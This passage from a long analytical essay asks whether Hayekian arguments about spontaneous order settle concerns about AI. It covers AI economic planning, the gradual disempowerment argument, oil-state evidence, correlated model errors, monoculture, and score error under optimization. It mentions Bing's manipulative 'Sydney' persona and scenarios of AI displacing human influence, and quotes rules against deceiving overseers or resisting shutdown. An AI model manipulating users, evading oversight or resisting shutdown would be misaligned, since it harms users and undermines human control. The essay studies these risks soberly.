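Hayek did have a theory that covers history beyond markets. As Caldwell summarizes it, societies adopted many of their rules for unknown or even accidental reasons, and the rules that gave groups an advantage survived. Critics object that survival doesn't make a rule good. Farming spread even though many early farmers were shorter than their predecessors, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* reports the related complaint that the theory is conservative.

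Hayek wrote that people stumbled on prices and might otherwise have built a completely different civilization, perhaps something like a termite colony. He denied saying that the result was the best possible system. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept what even critics of the market value, such as the freedom to choose one's work. This is a reasonable defense of prices, but not of every custom that has lasted. To defend any other custom, a Hayekian has to show that it does people some good.

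Market prices can also leave out costs to outsiders. Suppose a factory and its customer together gain $10 from a sale, but the factory's smoke does $15 of damage to the neighbors. The sale benefits both parties but leaves everyone together $5 worse off. The Hayekian answer is to change the rules so that people bear the costs they impose on others. If the factory has to pay the neighbors $15, the sale is no longer worth making. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself listed factory smoke and deforestation among the harms that prices don't account for.

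Econlib adds that people often manage shared resources well without the state, and cites Ostrom's research as an example of spontaneous order. But by Econlib's test, the fishing scheme in Alanya was a made order, because the fishers agreed on it. So a Hayekian can deal with externalities only by allowing some deliberate collective decisions.

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that "laissez-faire was planned". In his account, the British state deliberately built a national labor market through legislation, including the Poor Law of 1834, which restricted relief for people who could work. He thought the later movement to regulate markets was spontaneous, because people were reacting piecemeal to the damage markets caused.

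Hayek could accept much of this history, since he distinguished designing a framework for competition from directing what people do within it. The 1968 lecture even ends with a detailed proposal for setting wages. Employers as a group would guarantee workers as a group their previous total pay for a year. Each worker would receive about five-sixths of their old wage monthly, and the rest would depend on the profits of their firm or industry.

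Later, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek designed a constitution. One assembly would make only general rules and another would run the government. Members of the first would serve for 15 years, and people would vote for them once in their lives, at 45, choosing someone of their own age. This seems a strange project for an admirer of Ferguson, who had written that "No constitution is formed by concert", but Hayek could answer that a constitution sets the rules without determining the results.

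That answer makes it hard to combine Hayek with the skeptic. The framework of law strongly influences where a society goes. If people can design it well, they can make at least one large choice about their direction. If they can't, a market may lack the rules it needs to work well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hayek came to doubt whether politicians could supply such rules, because the benefits of a law often go to a few people while everyone shares the costs.

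### Whether AI could plan an economy

Economists were arguing about planning long before modern AI. Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that planners without real markets could not calculate what capital goods were worth. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices itself, and Hayek's 1945 essay was largely a reply to them. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* (2026), the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed in 1962 a nationwide Soviet computer network for economic planning, and Lange came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

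In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu rejected "AI socialism", in which an AI would work out the best use of everything. Even if an AI could do this, he wrote, whoever controlled it would have dangerous power. Stalin had enough information, and he starved five million Ukrainians by using it to take as much grain as possible, not by miscalculating. Acemoglu also agreed with Hayek that statistics can't capture much local knowledge.

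Acemoglu thought AI posed a deeper problem for people who rely on markets to keep knowledge decentralized. A few large companies were leading its development, and much of humanity might get its information from the same model. He concluded that decentralization is still desirable but may now require regulation. If so, Polanyi's point applies again, and a decentralized market in AI would be partly the work of planners.

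Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke answered newer planning proposals in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, which Human Progress republished. They argue that prices arise when people bid against each other for scarce things and bear the cost of their mistakes, so a computer could not collect the same information without a market or produce it by simulating one. They add that AI can process only data from the past and "can't discover what hasn't been imagined".

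The first argument works better against some proposals than others. In Ted Parson's *Max*, one of the proposals they criticize, the AI leaves markets running and adds taxes and subsidies to account for harms to third parties. Buyers and sellers would still produce real prices, though Max would have to estimate the harms.

The claim about discovery is too strong. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that AI models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. But the paper also explains why this success might not carry over to running an economy. A proof has a fixed goal and needs no hidden information, whereas a shopkeeper's goals keep changing and much of what the shopkeeper knows isn't in any database.

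The main dispute is over how much of that knowledge AI can capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the strongest position, that no computer could collect the information because it doesn't exist until people trade. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle.

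Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, offer a model that gives Hayek's argument a precise form and then weakens it. Imagine a chain of cafés with a headquarters and local managers. If only a manager can hold the local knowledge, the manager should own the café, because an owner gains more from learning what the neighborhood likes. AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and by letting headquarters process more of it. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more value if

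λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can process. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the unmultiplied value that a manager could produce without headquarters. With nine cafés and α = 0.4, λ has to exceed 4.5 if headquarters can process three cafés, but only 1.5 if it can process all nine. So if λ is 2, an AI that let headquarters process all nine would be enough to favor central ownership.

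Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of such a shift. In the 1980s, managers at Mrs. Fields cookie shops followed instructions from a headquarters computer system on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retailing has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of that rise came before current AI. And a retailer that plans its own stores still buys and sells at market prices, so its success doesn't show that anyone could plan an economy without market prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, such as those about rare situations with little data or those where milliseconds matter.

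Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* argues that AI will make planning harder. Millions of AI agents will buy and sell, and each will have to allow for what the others might do. More computing power would therefore make the planner more capable but also make the economy more complex. The argument assumes that no AI gets very far ahead of the rest, since one that did might be able to predict the others.

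### What a Hayekian can say about AI defaults

Hayek's view thus favors an economy of many competing AIs, provided the rules make their owners pay for harm to outsiders. It counts against having one AI, even a kind one, choose for everyone. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a popular picture of AI as a benevolent dictator. It also cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. A Hayekian would object that the AI systems in such an economy would have to decide whose goals come first, and that people would have fewer independent attempts to learn from.

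Concentrated AI defaults are a less extreme case, because users can often change them. A uniform default can even be useful where agreement matters more than the choice itself, as with the side of the road a country drives on or an AI system's default date format. Uniformity does more harm when people want different things, or when nobody yet knows the best answer. If twenty firms ask twenty different advisers how to organize their work, they may try twenty methods. If they all follow one model's default, they try one, and in the earlier example their chance of finding an improvement falls from 88% to 10%.

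AI may also gradually weaken people's ability to choose. The Cosmos Institute warns of AI as an "autocomplete for life" and cites Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that this happens to people who depend on others for every choice. If customers accept whatever an AI recommends, their purchases are also weaker evidence of what they know and want. The warning is plausible, but the institute's essay supports it with an analogy to nineteenth-century townships rather than evidence about people who use AI.

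Hayek did not judge an arrangement only by how it arose, and he called monopoly a "halfway house" between competition and central planning. A Hayekian defense of the concentration in AI would therefore need to show more than that the market produced it because customers freely chose the leading companies. It would also help little to argue that a default users can override may not be coercion in Hayek's narrow sense. The harm lies in what people fail to find out, and this can happen without anyone coercing them.

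So a Hayekian can consistently agree with the skeptic that concentrated AI defaults take no collective control away from humanity, but not that nothing is lost. The size of the loss depends on how easily people can change a default or switch to a rival, and on how much the rivals differ. Thinking Machines wants customers to be able to train their own values into a model, and it says openly that it benefits when they do. It warns that each laboratory uses its last flagship model to train and judge the next, so traits pass between generations. If ten companies' models all gave the same advice, customers could not try a different approach by switching companies.

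## The case that losing human participation is new

Hayek's market serves people partly because people do nearly everything in it. They do the work, earn and spend the wages, and hold the knowledge that goes into prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and cultures depend on people in a similar way, and that AI could end this dependence. This argument answers the skeptical reply because it holds even if no one ever chose humanity's direction. Unplanned systems served people tolerably because the systems stopped working without human participation, and people can lose that protection even if they never had control.

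### The argument in six claims

Most stories about AI taking over involve a sudden seizure of power. Gradual disempowerment requires no seizure, and no AI system has to disobey anyone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
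3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift, people may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

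People exert explicit influence when they try to change an outcome, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also exert implicit influence without trying. Even a king who never holds an election has to keep enough farmers alive to feed the army. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it.

The third claim depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did some essential jobs, those people would keep considerable leverage.

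### Workers and buyers

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for more than a century. So firms mostly sell to people, who can pay because other firms need their labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both the sum and the thinking that goes with it, which would leave workers with no other tasks to move to.

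Firms could reduce human participation without wanting to. A company that has people check every purchase may lose to one that lets a faster AI system decide. People also have less reason to train for a job if they expect AI to take it over, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

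The tin market from the previous section illustrates the second outcome. Six lots were for sale, and none of the three firms valued a lot at more than $50,000. Suppose a company that makes equipment only for other AI companies bids $55,000 for each lot. The cannery, the solder maker and the toy maker get no tin, and the price system has still allocated it to the highest bidder. Hayek's case for prices assumes that the bidders are people or ultimately serve people.

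### Believers

Customs and beliefs have always needed people to spread them. Many spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and money do. Others harm their followers, but those that do too much harm run out of followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, could survive only by winning converts, and they have almost died out. If AI systems wrote, repeated and recommended a belief, it could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed the people who held it.

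Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models. But people had spread Sydney because it fascinated them, so the example is weak evidence that culture can continue without human participation.

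*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It asserts that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but its only citation for this is a work from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require disempowerment to start in culture, since they think the pressure to use AI acts on each system separately.

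### Taxpayers and soldiers

Governments have needed their people for money, administration and defense. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders, and some may refuse.

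Suppose a government has 10,000 soldiers and needs 6,000 to hold the capital. If half refuse to fire on protesters, only 5,000 remain and the government falls. Now suppose it replaces 2,000 of the soldiers with machines that are equally effective and always obey. If half of the remaining 8,000 soldiers refuse, the government still has 4,000 soldiers and 2,000 machines, which is just enough. A mutiny by half the soldiers no longer brings down the government, though every citizen has the same legal rights as before. With 6,000 machines, the government could hold the capital even if every remaining soldier refused.

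### How a loss in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to restrain another can shift the burden onto the system doing the restraining. For example, if AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their living, at a time when it needed them less. They could try to protect themselves by making the state more democratic, but that would make it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

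Money can also buy influence over politics and culture. The tobacco industry used its wealth to sway both for decades, and AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, which supports the opposite view, but they did so while they still needed their citizens' votes, work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues show only that a loss could spread from one system to another.

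### States that live on oil

No state has yet managed without its people, but some have depended much less on taxing them. Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" if it gets much of its money from outside payments, such as those for oil. Such a state can keep taxes low, spend generously and buy the army's loyalty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares rentier states with future governments that live on AI revenue, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison works better for political influence than for poverty, since people can live comfortably and still have very little influence.

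In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. They measured democracy with an index from 0 to 1 that covers fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. The average score was 0.37.

Their method compares each country with its own usual level and with the average trend among the oil producers in the study. Suppose a country's score rises by 0.15 in the fifteen years after its peak, while the average trend rises by 0.06 over the same years. They attribute the difference, 0.09 or 9 percentage points, to the period after the peak.

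| Countries | Number | Rise in democracy score after 15 years, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 9 points |
| Peaked before 1980 | 14 | 8 points, not statistically significant |
| Peaked after 1980 | 22 | 13 points |
| Peaked after 1980, under 20 barrels per person a year | 16 | 14 points |
| Peaked after 1980, over 20 barrels per person a year | 6 | 20 points |

The estimates for the smaller groups come from separate calculations, so they don't average to 9. The difference between the last two groups is also not statistically significant.

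The timing fits the idea that governments respond to the people they need. The countries' scores followed the average trend before the peak and began to rise just after it. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 percentage points of GDP in the 27 countries with revenue data. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Still, another event could have coincided with the peaks and caused these changes. And the countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and after the peak they only stopped falling further behind.

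### The dispute over oil

Other researchers have doubted that oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2009), Haber and Menaldo objected that earlier studies compared countries that differed in too many other ways. They instead followed countries over long periods and found that greater dependence on resources did not go with less democracy. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed their data, which went back to 1800, and found that the relationship depended on the period.

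| Period | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy over the 22 years, compared with 29% for a country with oil. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments took control of oil that foreign companies had owned. One study they cite estimates that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross also estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

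Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any harm oil does to democracy is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped new democracies last in other regions. Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major oil producers. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. A well-established democracy might therefore cope better with AI revenue than a dictatorship.

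Studies within one country avoid some of the problems of comparing countries. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) compares two sources of money for Colombian towns. Property tax revenue rose when a national agency reassessed the value of local buildings and land, and oil royalties rose and fell with the world oil price. An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax raised school enrollment by 1.4% and an index of water quality by 14%. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect, although the law reserved royalties for such services. The published version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martínez 2025), adds that tax revenue made disciplinary cases against mayors less likely, while royalties made them more likely.

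An experiment in *Accountability and taxation* suggests why. Participants demanded more accountability for public money when they had both earned it by working and held it before paying it in tax. If people generally respond this way, a government could not fully restore accountability by giving everyone an AI dividend and taxing part of it back, because people would have held the money without earning it.

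The evidence makes it fairly likely that governments become less accountable when they need less from taxpayers, though the size of the effect varies greatly. Oil states test only part of the argument, because they still need human soldiers, officials and workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue, but oil workers went on strike in 1978 and he lost power the next year. A government with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have that weakness. But AI profits may go mainly to private companies, as much of the oil money did before the 1970s. Governments might then become more dependent on those companies.

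### Living from property

Retired people do little paid work, yet many live well and have plenty of political influence. If AI did all the work, everyone might live the same way, on income from shares, land or public pensions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership or a universal income could keep people prosperous, but still expect people's share of economic power to fall.

How far people's share of wealth falls depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with the total. Suppose households own 40% of an economy's wealth. After they pay for what they consume, their holdings grow by 5% a year, while total wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years they are more than eleven times as rich, but they own only about 4% of the total. Their share would hold steady if they earned the same returns as other owners and reinvested the same fraction of them. But households have to spend part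 of their returns on food and other needs, which leaves them a smaller fraction to reinvest than a company that AI systems run for its own growth.

Property also needs someone to protect it. A retiree's pension is safe partly because judges, police and voters expect to need pensions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' descendants did not starve, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. The objection therefore shows that people without jobs need not become poor if they own enough and the law keeps protecting them, but not that they would keep their influence over where society goes.

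### Whether there is any control to lose

We can't tell whether people have lost control unless we can say what control is. Voters often fail to get what most of them want, and a majority may not hold a consistent set of views, as in the example of the three councillors and the dam. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence with one number, but concedes that the number doesn't show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for research limited to military AI.

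But people can lose influence even if they never had complete control. Suppose a government adopts 45% of the policies that most people favor and 30% of the policies that most people oppose. Public opinion then makes a difference of 15 percentage points. If the figures later become 38% and 37%, the difference falls to 1 point, and people have lost most of their influence.

This measure has a serious flaw, because AI could change what people want. If AI systems persuaded the public to favor whatever the government already planned, the measured difference would rise while real influence fell. A good test would also have to check how people formed their opinions.

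### People whom earlier systems served badly

The claim that societies have served people tolerably well does not hold for everyone. Slave economies depended completely on enslaved workers, yet slaveholders treated them with great cruelty. Colonial governments likewise relied on the labor and taxes of people they oppressed. Being necessary therefore does not by itself protect people. Workers gain leverage from being able to withhold their work, and slaveholders used violence to prevent that.

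Kulveit and colleagues say they are not calling existing systems ethical or just, and acknowledge that past societies committed genocide. They argue only that dependence on people set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. That limit could be very weak, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

However, people whom the powerful did not need sometimes fared even worse. The farmers who displaced foragers wanted the foragers' land and had little use for their labor. Gradual disempowerment could put most of humanity in the foragers' position. People who have little influence today would have less to lose, but they would also lose some of the methods, such as strikes, that others in their position used to gain more.

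### Measuring a decline

The largest recent measurement concerns individuals rather than whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Losing a skill did not by itself count as disempowerment, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is not disempowered under this definition. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, and two members of the team also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

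Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged, and a few later regretted it. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But that trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

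Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. This weakens the expectation that customers will correct AI by switching to something better, although it may also mean that some people really do want to defer. The study covers one company's chatbot, and the team mostly could not see what users did afterward, so it gives little evidence about whether humanity's influence over governments or economies is falling.

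To find out, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular content that people create, and how complex laws become. These figures would reveal how much people rely on AI, but not whether people are losing influence. A company might let AI choose its suppliers and serve its customers better as a result. Better evidence would combine the use of AI with its effects on people:

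| System | Evidence that people are losing influence | Evidence that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of income falls, and production shifts from what households want to what AI companies want | AI does most work, but households own enough that firms still produce mainly for them |
| Culture | AI spreads ideas that people regret adopting, and they can't easily abandon them | People use AI heavily, but still question its advice and change their minds |
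| State | As AI revenue replaces income tax, public opinion affects policy less | Governments live on AI revenue for many years and respond to citizens as much as before |

Rising wages would not be strong evidence against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on other economists' simulations, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

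Governments will probably come to rely on AI revenue at different times, so researchers could study them much as Andersen and colleagues studied oil producers. But the oil study measured changes over fifteen years. If it takes that long to prove that citizens have lost influence, they may by then have little power left to reverse the loss.

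## The case that concentrated, optimized choice is new

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will push people out of institutions that have always needed them. A skeptic can answer that those institutions were never very human. For centuries, governments and companies have made decisions that none of their members would have made alone. If humanity kept its agency under them, it is hard to see why another inhuman decision-maker would take it away.

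People who think AI is different give two main arguments. A few companies set the defaults for more than a billion users, so large numbers of people may end up with the same mistakes and tastes. An AI system can also compare far more options than any committee, so a slightly wrong measure of success can lead it to a very bad choice.

### Inhuman decision-makers before AI

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers. People built them to make life safer and easier, but can't be sure of controlling them. Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) similarly compared the state to an automaton such as a watch. Hobbes didn't think this machine was clever, and believed that groups tend to be more foolish than their members. The state's advantage was that it would work no matter who ran it, even an idiot king.

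Runciman adds that people can copy modern states and corporations much as they copy machines. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, yet both prosper under what seems to be the same blueprint. As these organizations spread, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this change the "First Singularity", borrowing futurists' name for a coming transformation by AI. On this view, humanity handed over many of its largest decisions long ago. Runciman writes that if a war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and corporations will have done it, not really "us".

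In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues treat markets, bureaucracies and elections as ways of processing information. A price condenses a huge number of facts about supply and demand, as Hayek argued, and an election result condenses opinions. These summaries are useful but lossy, so nobody can recover the original details from them. A large AI model is likewise a lossy summary of what people have written. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

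Summaries that left out important information did harm long before AI. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing. Instabilities built up in the housing market and led to the 2008 financial crisis. If an AI default leaves out something important, the failure will be of the same kind.

The claim that AI models are not agents has held up less well. In early 2025, Farrell and colleagues thought AI systems were very far from being able to act on a changing world and form new goals. Companies now have models that carry out tasks and delegate parts of them to other AI systems. But the skeptic's argument doesn't depend on this claim. Runciman's comparison may be even stronger if AI systems are agents, because states and corporations are agents too.

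Runciman thinks AI could still make a difference. States and corporations have never fully escaped their human origins, because people do their work, but he fears that they might one day cooperate with AI systems and leave people out. This fear is close to the argument about participation, whereas the arguments from concentration and from search could hold even if everyone kept their job.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

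Having many separate decision-makers is useful partly because their mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 10,000 shopkeepers each estimate how much demand will grow, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by only 0.1 points. More generally, if *n* people make errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error in their average is

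10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.25, perhaps because many of the shopkeepers ask the same AI model, the typical error is 5 points, and adding a million more shopkeepers would barely reduce it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every institution uses the same model, the errors become perfectly correlated, and having many decision-makers no longer helps.

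Each person may still have good reason to use the shared model. Suppose three doctors vote on a diagnosis, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. If an AI model is right 85% of the time, each doctor does better by following it, but if all three follow it, the panel is right only 85% of the time. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that, more generally, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind "algorithmic monoculture", after the planting of a single crop.

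People could avoid monoculture by using rival companies' models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but rival models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

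*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports, for example, that when several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Correlated errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, since it also weighted weaker and stronger models equally. Some of the wrong answers may also tempt human lawyers.

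Shared errors may also affect some people more than others. Farrell and colleagues point out that large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. A default that works well for most users may therefore repeatedly fail the people whose situations are unusual.

### Similar answers to open questions

Many choices about humanity's direction have no single right answer, so tests with right answers are not the best evidence about them. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and selected 100 for testing. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

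To compare the answers, Jiang and colleagues used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists match as closely as possible.

| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, same request | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |
| Different models, same request | Averages from 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Answers paired at random | 0.1 to 0.2 |

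Some answers shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

Training may contribute to this sameness. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and the raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Developers commonly use automated graders in training, and these graders matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A grader that scores one of several equally good answers higher could train a model to keep giving that one. Models from different companies may also resemble each other because they were trained on overlapping data, but Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

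Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the random pairs make a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, so they will look alike even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers with different ideas to the same request, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the random pairs suggest.

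Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated a test in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 18.4% used a sculptor, the next most common image. Some answers offered several metaphors. Other topics produced more variety.

That much agreement is striking, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If four in five people would have written about a river anyway, AI takes away little variety. Neither team measured what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but abandoned the results because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

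Choosing a fair baseline is a wider problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can nearly disappear depending on how much agreement the analyst expects and which models and questions the analyst includes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that rival models offer less variety than their number suggests, but it does not yet show that they offer less variety than people do.

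### What developers' rules leave open

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and they could use these rules to settle open-ended questions publicly. But the rules mostly determine who may change an answer, as with Anthropic's and OpenAI's adjustable defaults. Both companies also try to keep a model from pushing its own views. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

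Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. It starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and describes technology's purpose as advancing human civilization and flourishing. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarizes the main rules. The code's red lines, which users and businesses can't override, forbid helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people to evade oversight, and resisting shutdown. Models must stay within the bounds operators request and may not expand their goals on their own. Any AI system they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

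These rules would prevent some kinds of AI takeover, but AI defaults would still have plenty of influence. Suppose a town asks an AI system to plan its bus routes within a budget. Thousands of timetables fit the budget, and some favor commuters while others favor retired people. The system can stay within its bounds and still decide whose journey takes longer. It could ask the town about its priorities, but a timetable involves hundreds of small choices, and nobody will want to answer a question about each. A commitment to human flourishing doesn't help much either, because it doesn't settle which group should get the shorter journeys.

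Still, written rules have an advantage over markets because anyone can read a document like Microsoft's draft and complain about it, while the weight a market gives to commuters isn't written down anywhere.

### How a wider search can go wrong

To choose a timetable, the AI system needs a way to score the candidates. Picking the highest-scoring one is a simple case of optimization, and the result depends on the errors in the score.

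Suppose that

score = true value + error

where the error is independent of the true value. Both average zero, so a true value of zero means that a timetable is no better than one picked at random. Suppose also that both follow the familiar bell curve, or normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. If the winning timetable scores 6, how good is it? The true value and the error have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to account for the high score. On average each contributes 3. Half of any gain in score is therefore real, whether the system compares ten timetables or a million.

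Now suppose that the error has the same standard deviation but heavy tails, so that most errors are small and a few are enormous. For example, the scoring program might misread a few timetables and score them as if every passenger arrived instantly. In the table, the errors follow a standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, rescaled), and the true values are still normally distributed.

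| Timetables compared | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

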